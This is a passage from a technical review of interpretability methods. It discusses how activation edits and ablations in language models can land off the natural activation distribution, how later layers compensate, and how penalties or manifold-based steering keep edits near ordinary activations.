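This is a problem for tools that rely on a distance threshold. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, flags edited activations whose Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The library labels a flagged edit as probably harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, but genuine effects can be that large. The threshold is also very low for activations with many coordinates. The average squared distance of natural activations equals their number of coordinates, so a typical activation with 768 coordinates has a distance of about 28.

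Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, this gave scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the scores on the three larger models were between 0.39 and 0.70. The parabola has the same problem, because each coordinate can be in its usual range even when the combination is unusual.

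Planted pathways cannot show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The main exception occurred in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the few directions in which activations vary most. About 30% of its successful edits on a verb-agreement task then showed signs of relying on neurons outside their usual ranges. The same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unusual, so it could have missed many natural cases of this kind.

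### Later layers that compensate

Later layers sometimes compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect and observed it even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined resample ablations of single heads on text from the whole pretraining distribution and found that later components compensate only partly and inconsistently.

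Compensation does not by itself contradict the theorems, since an intervention is supposed to affect the target's descendants. It would be a problem if the ablation activated mechanisms that ordinary inputs never use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablations usually do not do this.

They studied models that judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ their midpoint. Setting the neuron to $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

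$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's verdict, and measured how much later components contributed. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. For 52 of them, it rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two others fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. This suggests that the components respond to the signal in the same way with and without an ablation. In the most prominent cases, they already contributed against the verdict in ordinary runs, and an ablation reduced that contribution. The evidence for linearity comes mainly from true-or-false judgements and covers only doses between −1 and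 1.

Zero ablation can fall far outside this range. If the neuron's activation is 5 on the statement and 6 on its partner, setting it to 0 gives a dose of 11, which makes the signal eleven times as strong instead of removing it. Mean ablation with a mean of 5.4 gives a dose of 0.2, which removes most of the signal.

### What fixed weights rescue

Wu and colleagues write that the disputed effects are "simply facts about how networks work". Editing an activation does not change the weights, so the output is what the network computes from that activation, however unusual the activation is.

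The argument is sound for claims about the edit itself. If a company adds a steering vector to a model it deploys, the unusual activations are the ones that matter. The same is true when Asiaee deletes a neuron and moves its constant into the bias. Liu and Chen also accept that activity outside the usual range may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour.

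In the site reading, fixed weights also keep the mixing function the same in every dataset, but they do not guarantee that it stays linear, polynomial or injective at the edited activations.

Claims about how the network produces its ordinary outputs need more support, because a dormant pathway plays no part in those outputs. Fixed weights also do not justify interpreting the ablation as an intervention on a concept. They determine what follows when a researcher changes the activations from $(2,4)$ to $(2,0)$, but $(2,0)$ is not on the parabola, so no value of $z$ corresponds to it.

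### Keeping edits near ordinary activations

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term to the DAS training objective. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the edited activation should have, and penalise the edited activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy.

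Another version of the penalty applies only to the subspaces that matter for the task. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were at least 99.7% accurate. The subspaces found with the penalty also worked better on classes with a different spacing.

The penalty does not distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance does not rule out dormant pathways. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which may not exist if two variables always change together. Even when such examples exist, their average can lie outside the set of natural activations if that set is curved.

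Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in later layers. For planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on them from at least 98.5% to under 5% on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small. DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

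Other methods move activations along the natural set. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering along a curve through natural activations produces outputs that resemble ordinary ones, while steering in a straight line does not. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast for a model that predicts numbers from a distribution with a changing mean. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the natural set from unlabeled data.

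On the parabola, moving from $z$ to $z+1$ changes the activations by $(1,\,2z+1)$. This change depends on $z$, so no fixed vector can produce it for every input, even though the edit is a shift in the latent variable $z$. Moving every input to the same point on the curve would be a deterministic hard intervention on $z$.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) moves activations in small steps along a sphere. The size and direction of the steps depend on the starting activation, so the edit is a soft intervention. Staying on the sphere preserves an activation's length, but the result may still be off-distribution if ordinary activations occupy only part of the sphere.

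Moving an activation back to the natural set after an ablation can also change the type of intervention. Zeroing the second coordinate of $(3,9)$ gives $(3,0)$, and the nearest point on the parabola is $(1,1)$. In general, the correction moves $z$ to the number $t$ that satisfies

$$t+2t^3=z.$$

Every $z$ gives a different $t$, so anyone who knows the formula can recover $z$ from the edited activations. The original edit was a hard intervention on the second activation, but the corrected edit only shrinks $z$ and removes no information about the input.

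Corrections can also undo the independence that a hard intervention creates. In the uniform example, resampling $z_2$ can give the pair $(0.9,0.1)$. The nearest ordinary pair is $(0.5,0.5)$, so moving to it also changes $z_1$. If the researcher keeps $z_1=0.9$ and corrects only $z_2$, then $z_2$ has to rise to 0.9, and its lower limit depends on $z_1$ again. Both corrections remove the new combinations that Ahuja and colleagues' theorem uses to identify the target.
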